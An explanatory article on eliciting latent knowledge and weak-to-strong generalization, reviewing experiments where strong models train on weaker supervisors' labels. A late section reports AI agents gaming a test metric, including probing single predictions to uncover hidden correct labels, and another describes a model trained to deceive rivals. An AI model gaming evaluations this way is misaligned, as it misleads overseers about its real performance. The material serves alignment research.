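# Do trained students, probes and reward models learn their supervisor's errors or the truth?

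## Two rules that fit the same labels, and how experiments tell them apart

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows when the people training it cannot check the answer. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, that described the problem and tried out a series of possible solutions on paper. Developers train models on answers, or labels, that people supply, and people make mistakes, so a model may learn to give either the right answer or the answer its labeller would have given.

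The distinction matters most to anyone who hopes to keep an AI system safe by asking it questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that if a model's outputs can differ from what it knows, a guarantee about the outputs doesn't extend to the knowledge. Researchers have since built small versions of the problem in which the experimenter has the right answers and can therefore see which of the two rules a model learned.

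### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes in what a camera shows and a planned sequence of actions, then outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge from these videos whether the diamond looks safe, and the system searches for plans they would approve. Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have only the video to judge by. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video just as reassuring as a plan that stops a thief.

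However, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. It correctly predicts a picture of a diamond because its computation accounts for the trick that will put the picture there. In this sense, a model "knows" something that its overseers do not, which does not imply that it is conscious.

An obvious remedy is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The developers train the reporter on simple scenes, where a person can be sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly in scenes that no person could follow.

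Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents as true. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and describes its location in human terms, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator takes little from the predictor except the video. It works out what a person would conclude from watching it and gives that answer, errors included. When a thief leaves a good fake behind, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

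### Why the labels do not decide

Suppose the developers label 10,000 simple scenes correctly. The direct translator matches every label, provided the predictor itself understands the scenes. The human simulator does too, because each label is what a person concluded. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures the mismatch between its answers and the labels. Both reporters have the same loss here, so which one training produces must depend on something else, such as the model's architecture, its earlier training or the length of the new training.

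Now suppose the labeller gets 200 of the scenes wrong, always by missing the same sort of fake. The direct translator mismatches those 200 labels, while the human simulator matches them all. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes this worse, because at the same error rate a million labels contain 20,000 that only the simulator matches. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues conclude that a training set would in some sense need zero systematic error, meaning no mistakes that follow a pattern in the input. They still focused mostly on perfect labels, because they saw several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors and because training could produce the human simulator even without any.

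If the labeller's errors are instead random slips, such as hitting the wrong key on two percent of scenes, nothing in a scene predicts whether its label is wrong. The best guess at each label is therefore still the true answer, and simulating the labeller brings no advantage.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned these arguments into theorems. They consider an idealised agent that acts optimally under every change in its circumstances. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", their term for a human simulator that may predict any grading mechanism, not only a human. Their second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that depends only on behaviour may still produce the simulator. Their example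 is a model trained on an engineer's verdicts about whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every verdict is right, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer are both optimal in training, but they give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The first theorem is strong, but no real network is optimal in the sense it requires. The second shows that training can produce a simulator in this case, but not how often it does.

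Better labels make the two rules disagree in fewer cases, but don't eliminate the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene using inside knowledge. Those labels would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that imitates an onlooker thorough enough to check for every trick a human operator might think of. The second reporter would still fail on a trick that no human understands.

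If training always found the rule with the lowest loss, patterned mistakes in the labels would always produce the human simulator. But real training uses limited data and stops early, so it may settle on a different rule. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, describes this in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the labeller's habits than for the truth, but a model that has already learned a lot about the subject may start with a much higher prior on the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument from simplicity. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, so a model that already has a concept of the right answer may not fit scattered errors. It is more likely to learn a mistake that follows a simple rule, such as rewarding answers that agree with the user, because learning that one rule removes a lot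 of loss. The outcome also depends on which errors the student can represent, a point that Li and Cai (2026) develop mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value*.

### What an experiment needs

Nobody can run the SmartVault test directly on a system that knows more than anyone, because nobody would have the correct answers to grade it against. An experiment that imitates this case therefore needs a labeller that makes mistakes, a student that could know the right answer when the labeller doesn't, and ground truth (the correct answers) that the experimenter keeps out of the student's training.

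Many later experiments follow the design of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team first trained a small language model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score is the strong ceiling. The ceiling is needed because a student may repeat a mistake only because it can't produce the right answer, and such a mistake has no bearing on ELK.

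The ceiling also helps with a mismatch between the goal of ELK and what experiments measure. The goal is honesty, which Friedl and colleagues define as giving the answer the agent itself considers most probable. Experiments measure truthfulness, which is whether the answer is correct. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest and wrong. Scoring against ground truth is therefore a fair measure of honesty only on questions the student is able to get right.

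Researchers have to be careful to keep the correct answers out of the student's training. EleutherAI's version of the experiment used four separate sets of data: correct answers for training the supervisor, the supervisor's labels for training the student, more of the supervisor's labels for deciding when to stop, and correct answers for the final test. It is easy to use correct answers for the third set by mistake. Burns and colleagues found that stopping when the student's true accuracy peaked improved its score, but they called this cheating because people supervising a model that knows more than they do could not tell when that peak occurred.

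In this design, the experimenter finetunes the strong student, a model already trained on a large body of text, by further adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the new labels. The finetuned model is itself the reporter.

To build a truth probe, a researcher feeds statements to a model, records its activations (the numbers that one of its layers computes), and fits a small classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones. This leaves the model unchanged. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. A probe at 0.1 scores the false item higher nine times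 out of ten, so it has picked up something related to truth, but with the wrong sign.

People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choice. Developers then train an assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Imitating the human judge is the stated goal of the reward model's training, and a perfect human simulator would get a perfect score on the usual test. The ELK question is whether the reward model's scores follow the quality of the answers in cases that people misjudge.

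### Counting recovered knowledge and copied errors

Burns and colleagues summarise a student's success as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) ÷ (ceiling score − supervisor score)

A student that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including its errors, has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. The scores used to compute PGR can be accuracies or, as in EleutherAI's version, AUROCs.

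PGR measures how much better the student did than the supervisor, but not how often it copied the supervisor's mistakes. Error agreement measures the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats. The two measures can give very different impressions. For example, a supervisor might score 70% on 1,000 yes-or-no questions where the ceiling is 90%, and the student might agree with 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones.

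| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Supervisor wrong | 135 | 165 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The student's accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.80, and its PGR is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.5. The student closed half the gap but repeated more than half of the supervisor's errors. Other combinations give the same PGR. A student that kept all 700 right answers would need to correct 100 of the 300 wrong ones, giving an error agreement of 67%. If it kept 85% of the right answers, it would need to correct 205 of the wrong ones, and error agreement would fall to about 32%.

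Error agreement also needs a baseline, because a student can make the same error as its supervisor without learning it from the supervisor's labels. The ceiling model in this example was trained without those labels and still gets 100 questions wrong. If its errors were independent of the supervisor's, about 30 of them would fall among the 300 questions the supervisor gets wrong. If the same questions are hard for both models, the overlap could be as high as 100. Some of the student's 165 repeated errors may therefore not come from the labels. The best baseline is the rate at which the ceiling model repeats the supervisor's wrong answers. That rate could be at most 33%, well below the student's error agreement of 55%.

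### A rule that is neither

So far we have considered two rules, but many more fit any finite set of labels. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They dismiss it because they expect ordinary regularisation, meaning techniques that push training towards simpler functions, to rule it out. Less contrived alternatives are harder to dismiss. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a result by Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested truth probes on negated statements. The probes did badly, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

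In Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a language model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and its task is to report the bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. Jayabahu fitted a probe on conversations with allies, using the true bit as the label. In those conversations the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the fitting data cannot show which of them the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, and there the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006 in a model whose training had rewarded it for deceiving rivals. The probe ranked the bits almost perfectly in reverse, as a detector of the prescribed answer would. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000, so the true bit could still be decoded from the model. (The second probe had more examples to learn from, and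 the prompt states the bit outright, which makes this an easy case.) Every label in the experiment was correct, so the prescribed answer does not represent a labeller's mistake.

A third rule of this kind is easy to overlook in a yes-or-no task. On each of the supervisor's 300 errors in the worked example, the student must match either the truth or the supervisor, because there are only two possible answers. A student that had learned to follow a statement's confident tone, for example, would match the truth on some errors and the supervisor on others, so its error agreement would make it look like a blend of direct translator and human simulator. To detect such a rule, the experimenter needs questions on which the truth and the supervisor agree but the tone suggests the opposite answer.

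## Strong models finetuned on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues tested students on three kinds of task. The students did better than they would have by copying their supervisors, but worse than strong models trained on correct labels. The results varied a lot by task.

### Language questions, chess puzzles and ChatGPT data

The models all came from the GPT-4 family. They shared the same general architecture and pretraining data but differed in size. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

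Burns and colleagues turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several question-and-answer pairs, each either right or wrong. They balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%. They then trained the supervisor on the correct answers to half of each dataset and had it label the other half with probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance that an answer was right. The student trained on these probabilities for up to two passes through the data. Training stopped when the student best matched the supervisor on a separate set of questions.

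In the chess task, the model reads the moves that led to a position and writes the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. The test set had 5,000 more. Because a position has many possible wrong moves, the student and the supervisor can both be wrong without making the same mistake, unlike in a yes-or-no task.

The remaining task uses OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT's reward models. Each example is a conversation, two possible replies and a person's choice between them. The model gives the replies scores s₁ and s₂, and estimates the probability that the person preferred the second reply as σ(s₂ − s₁), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The person's choice is treated as ground truth, even if it was a poor one.

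### How much of the gap the students recovered

On the language tasks, PGR was positive in almost every pairing of supervisor and student. It exceeded 20% even for the weakest supervisors and often exceeded 50% for the largest students. One reason may be that very large models need little training to do these tasks. When Burns and colleagues prompted models with just five correctly answered examples on seven of the datasets, the largest models did about as well on many of these tasks as they did after finetuning.

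On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without finetuning.

On the reward data, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap was fairly small.

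| Task | PGR after ordinary finetuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero to above 40% | PGR falls | Training through intermediate sizes |
| ChatGPT reward data | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Little improvement | Extra training on the conversations |

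In bootstrapping, the small model's labels train a slightly larger model, which labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved the chess results, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on the reward data. That makes some sense, because chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between the models widened.

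On the reward data, the student did better when it was first trained to reproduce the text of the conversations and replies, good and bad alike, without labels showing which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to salience, meaning how readily training picks up a feature that the model already represents. Training on many replies may make their quality more salient. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned something new from them.

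### Signs that students copy errors

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) uses information theory to show that the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the optimisation. So a positive PGR depends on the student not fitting the supervisor's labels too closely.

On the reward data, Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy against ground truth often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student seems to have been learning the supervisor's systematic errors, which carry over to new examples. The usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen many times, doesn't explain the fall, because the student sees each example only once in the first epoch.

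The size of the loss depends on the task. Using ground truth to choose when to stop training raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward data. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the supervisor. These gains are a rough measure of the accuracy lost in the later part of training.

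How often the student and supervisor give the same answer is more direct evidence. On all three kinds of task, their agreement after ordinary finetuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have agreed with some of the supervisor's wrong answers. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the supervisor was right on 700 and the student agreed with it on 665 + 165 = 830, so at least 130 of those agreements must have been on wrong answers. Copying need not explain all of them.

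Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate and their training rewarded imitation. On chess and the reward data, larger students also agreed less with the supervisor. They suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data, and they point to similar findings from research on distillation, where one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Their tests with artificial errors suggest that it matters how easy the errors are to imitate.

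Part of the trend could have a simpler explanation. A larger model answers more questions correctly, so it would share fewer errors with a small supervisor even if its tendency to imitate were the same. Comparing each student with a ceiling model of its own size would help separate the effect of greater accuracy from that of less imitation.

Burns and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the students' internal activations on a subset of the language tasks. A probe fitted with correct labels to the original large model reached 72% accuracy on average. The same kind of probe reached 78% when the model had first been finetuned on the supervisor's flawed labels. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so finetuning on flawed labels before probing closed 60% of the gap. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the finetuned student's own answers. Finetuning on flawed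 labels had made the truth easier to extract from the student, even though its answers still reflected some of the supervisor's mistakes. However, fitting the probe required correct labels, which are not available in the real problem.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

If the student copies errors because its loss rewards agreement, one option is to change the loss. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own current answer:

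L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's label, and f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when a prediction equals its target, and α is the weight on the student's own answer. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards the single target (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x).

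Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.8 chance of being true and the student gives it 0.3. Ordinary finetuning moves the student towards 0.8. The student's answer rounds to 0, so with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, and training moves the student further from the supervisor. With α at 0.5 the target is 0.4, which raises the student's probability slightly but still leaves it answering "no".

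Two details keep this from failing early in training. The weight α starts at zero, so the student first learns from the labels alone, and then rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The cut-off for rounding also changes so that exactly half the answers in each batch count as "yes". Otherwise, a student that leaned towards "yes" could reinforce that bias until it answered "yes" to everything.

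The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so the result for full GPT-4 is unlikely to come from tuning to the test setting.

As hoped, the improvement also seems to have come from students repeating fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which was the main reason they agreed with their supervisors less. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the ground truth more often than it matched its supervisor, even though it had trained only on the supervisor's labels. Stopping training at the ideal moment now added only about 5 points of PGR, down from 15.

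But the method did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning for smaller students, and it often failed to help when the student and supervisor were close in size or when larger models did worse on a dataset even with correct labels. The moving cut-off requires a task with only a few possible answers and a rough idea of how common each one is, so it can't be used for writing chess moves or open-ended text. The loss also strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards, whether or not it is true. If the student has a misconception of its own, or has already picked up the supervisor's, the loss makes it more confident in the mistake.

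Burns and colleagues tried many other remedies, including stronger regularisation, updates to only a small part of the model, losses designed for noisy labels, and training on rephrased questions, but found no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the supervisor's labels made the students worse at simulating the supervisor, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end.

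### What other teams found

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of the 25 language datasets, which made those four uninformative. PGR was positive on all the other 21, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models.

The evidence for the confidence loss is weaker. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to sizes at which Burns and colleagues also saw little effect, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the large gains with GPT-4. EleutherAI also tried retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers, and dropping the tenth of the data where a probe disagreed most with the supervisor, but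 neither helped consistently. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary finetuning might already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks.

A high PGR may partly reflect knowledge the student learned from its supervisor, not just latent knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the more similar the supervisor and student were before training, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this is because similar models tend to have similar accuracy, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after controlling for the accuracy gap. The paper concludes that eliciting what the student already knows plays an important role, but that the supervisor also passes on knowledge the student lacks. If so, the usual ceiling, a copy of the student trained on correct answers, is too low, because a student that combined both models'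 knowledge could beat it.

Theory gives another reason why students can beat their supervisors, which is that they may be unable to express some of the supervisors' errors. Li and Cai describe a simple case in which the student is a linear model that can express the right answer. The supervisor's error then splits into a part the student can express and a part it can't. The student learns all of the first part and none of the second, so its squared error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the size of the second part. The student can therefore improve on its supervisor without any preference for truth.

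Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot always reveal whether a student has improved on its supervisor. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors, labels and students, in which only the unseen right answers differ. One of the students does better than its supervisor in the first situation and worse in the second, and no amount of unlabelled data could show which situation holds. EleutherAI makes a related practical point that even if a model happens to generalise as its developers hope, someone has to verify this with labels more reliable than the ones it trained on.

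### Choosing which labels to trust

Burns and colleagues tried to filter out wrong labels by training only on the 5% to 20% in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when only about 60% of the supervisor's labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were.

Later methods choose labels more carefully. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer. It uses the strong model's own answers as labels for those questions and smoothed versions of the supervisor's labels for the rest. This beat competing methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct, and trains the student only on the labels judged trustworthy. The paper calls the resulting transfer near-lossless,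 and the process can repeat across several generations of students. But training a network to identify correct labels requires some labels that people already know to be correct, and in the ELK setting those would all come from questions that people can check.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) argues that filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so the student generalises badly to hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the questions and the labels, and reached a PGR of up to 100% on mathematics for some models. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that training on a weaker model's written answers can degrade abilities the strong model already had.

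### Methods found by Claude agents

The largest reported improvement came from a search by AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and they reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

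One method, with a PGR of 0.93, makes little use of the supervisor's labels. It starts by showing the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and fitting a probe to its activations without any labels. This technique, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that gives confident answers that flip when the replies swap places. The probe can separate better replies from worse ones but doesn't identify which are better, so the method picks the sign that agrees with the supervisor more often. It then finetunes the student on the supervisor's labels, mostly on examples where the supervisor and the probe agree. Finally, without using any labels, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places. The method repeats this process 16 times and combines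 the resulting models.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each label as a piece of evidence. It asks the strong model, before any finetuning, which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders. This gives a prior probability for each answer. The method then estimates how often the supervisor is right on examples of each kind, for example when the supervisor is unsure or when the strong model's answer changes with the prompt. Bayes' rule combines the two:

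P(answer | label) ∝ P(label | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 0.3 chance of being better, and the supervisor prefers A. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better rises only to 0.39, so the other reply is still more likely to be better. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the chance rises to 0.79, and A becomes the more likely choice. The student trains on these combined probabilities. The method then re-estimates the supervisor's reliability from the student's own predictions, and runs this cycle twice.

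Both methods change the training so that the strong model's own judgement can overrule the supervisor's label, rather than relying on ordinary training to teach it the truth instead of the supervisor's errors. They work to the extent that this judgement is good and easy to elicit, and they failed when it wasn't.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The next best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's answers before finetuning, which were much less accurate on code.

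They then applied the Bayesian method to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people found more helpful. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, although its PGR on the original task was well below the probe method's. The strong model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspects it asked for them badly, because it had the model pick A or B without reasoning first. The trial doesn't show whether these ideas work on large models, and nothing so far suggests that the 0.97 would carry over to them.

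The 0.97 also calls for caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, with correct answers guiding the choice of methods and even of random seeds. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents developed the methods on other data, though the researchers still adjusted some settings.

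Some agents found ways to raise PGR without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge:

- On mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent had the student always choose it.
- On code, agents worked out which model had written each solution and learned which models were more often right. They also ran the code against tests and read off the answer.
- By changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up, agents could discover the correct label for that example. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

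Anthropic detected these tricks and disqualified the entries, but it had predicted none of them. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also scored well on the harder test questions meant to catch overfitting. A high PGR alone therefore can't establish that a student's answers reflect its own knowledge, so someone also has to check how the method gets its score.

### People as the weak supervisor

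ELK is about human supervisors, and none of the work above uses them. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than today's models imitate small models, and they suggest testing whether the results are similar with human supervisors. A few studies have started to do this.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, trained students to imitate full answers written by small models or by people working under time pressure. Students trained on the small models' answers did better than their supervisors on mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, but they picked up errors and did much worse than the same models trained on correct answers.

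Developers usually follow this kind of training with a second stage based on people's comparisons of the model's answers. Ye and colleagues found that this added little or nothing when the comparisons were also unreliable. To stop the student from learning the flaws in the comparisons, they had to keep it close to the first-stage model, which also kept it from unlearning that stage's errors. Using the comparisons to repair the training data worked better. Whenever the supervisor preferred the student's answer to the original, they replaced the original, and then they retrained the model. This also worked with the time-pressed people as supervisors and a student with 70 billion parameters. The student could evidently write better answers than it did after its first round of training on human examples.

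Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found that models do much better than people at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test pairs. A Llama model was right about 80% of the time with correctly labelled examples in its prompt, but well below that with the annotators' labels. The annotators had labelled only 53.8% of the 48 example pairs correctly, which is close to chance, so their labels gave the model very little information about the task. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the model was simulating people.

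In the same study, models judged which chat replies were more helpful and harmless. Models trained on comparisons that each came from one person agreed with the majority vote of four people 65.5% of the time, and models trained on labels they had generated themselves agreed 68.0% of the time. Training on individual people's choices therefore made the models slightly less accurate, but accuracy here was measured against human opinion, so the test can't detect errors that most people share.

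A student can also outperform the people it learns from without having any information they lack. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on records of human chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that this can happen when the model picks its most probable move rather than sampling from all the moves it has learned. If players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one in many positions, so the model plays it. But when most players would make the same mistake in a position, the model makes it too.

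## Which supervisor errors a student copies

The pattern of errors mattered for the model trained on many players' chess games, and it also matters with a single supervisor. Two supervisors that each get 30% of their labels wrong can produce very different students, because a student tends to copy the errors it can predict and can average out the rest.

### The price of learning a mistake

Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of its yes-or-no labels wrong and the student already knows every right answer. If the errors are random, the student does best by giving the true answer a probability of 0.7. Its average loss, in nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), is then

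−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

No other prediction has a lower expected loss, so the truth remains the best answer however many labels the developers collect.

Suppose the errors follow a rule, such as that the supervisor is wrong whenever a question contains a negation. A student that ignores the rule still loses 0.61 nats per example, while a student that learns it predicts every label and loses almost nothing. But specifying the exception takes some amount of information, K nats. In Bayesian terms, the student's prior makes "the truth with random slips" e^K times as probable as "the truth except when the question contains a negation". Each label reduces that exponent by about 0.61 on average, so the second hypothesis becomes more probable after about K/0.61 examples.

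The same calculation for lower error rates, with a rule that costs 1,000 nats, gives:

| Share of wrong labels | Nats saved per example | Examples before the rule pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.20 | about 5,000 |
| 1% | 0.056 | about 18,000 |

With cleaner labels, copying the supervisor's errors becomes advantageous later, but it still does eventually. Neural network training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

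Most real errors are neither random nor perfectly predictable. A student with enough data will tend to give the supervisor's usual answer on each kind of question it can tell apart. For example, half the questions might be long and half short, with length the only thing that helps the student predict the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor errs on 40% of the long questions and 20% of the short ones, its overall error rate is 30%, but it is usually right on both kinds, so the student can get everything right. If the supervisor errs on 60% of the long questions and none of the short ones, its overall error rate is still 30%, but the student learns the wrong answer to every long question and so is wrong more often than its supervisor, on 50% of all questions.

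### Same error rate, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested these ideas in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They recorded the activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on those activations. The supervisors used only the first k activations and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining activations a weight of zero. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

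The students hardly improved on these supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training slightly penalised large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' errors with random ones at the same rates, by flipping correct labels. The students were far more accurate than these labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 activations. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

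They also finetuned whole models on language tasks with several artificial sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. In different sets, they flipped the labels of:

- random questions
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model got right most confidently

Results varied widely with the type of error. Students began to copy errors on the longest prompts much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors. This is to be expected, because a model can detect that a prompt is long without understanding its subject. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training. Burns and colleagues warn that it is easy to choose errors that give good results, and that random errors are very unlike the mistakes people would make when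 supervising a more capable model.

In its most extreme test, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and then asking for the student's own answer. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, an added term that rewards confidence in the student's own answers. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied a lot.

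The added sentence made the training labels easier for the student to predict. The labels still came from the weak model, and the sentence didn't remove any of the student's knowledge. The better results on the original tasks therefore seem to depend on the supervisor being hard to imitate. A real labeller's verdict wouldn't appear in the prompt, but a model that understood the labeller well enough could work it out.

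### Why disagreement can mean improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. They consider questions with numerical answers. Let t(x) be the right answer to question x, w(x) the supervisor's answer and s(x) the student's. The distance between any two of these functions is the average squared difference between their answers:

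d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

Of all the functions the student can express, training picks the one closest to the supervisor. The distance that remains, d(s, w), is the misfit. The theorem is

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The proof is short. Write t − w as (t − s) + (s − w), then square it and take the average:

d(w, t) = d(s, t) + d(s, w) + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)]

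The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To see why it isn't, imagine moving the student a small fraction λ of the way from s towards the truth. Its squared distance from the supervisor becomes

d(s, w) + 2λE[(t − s)(s − w)] + λ²d(s, t)

If the student can express this new function, its distance from w is at least d(s, w), because s was the closest function available. Subtracting d(s, w) and dividing by λ gives 2E[(t − s)(s − w)] + λd(s, t) ≥ 0. This holds for λ arbitrarily close to zero, so the first term can't be negative.

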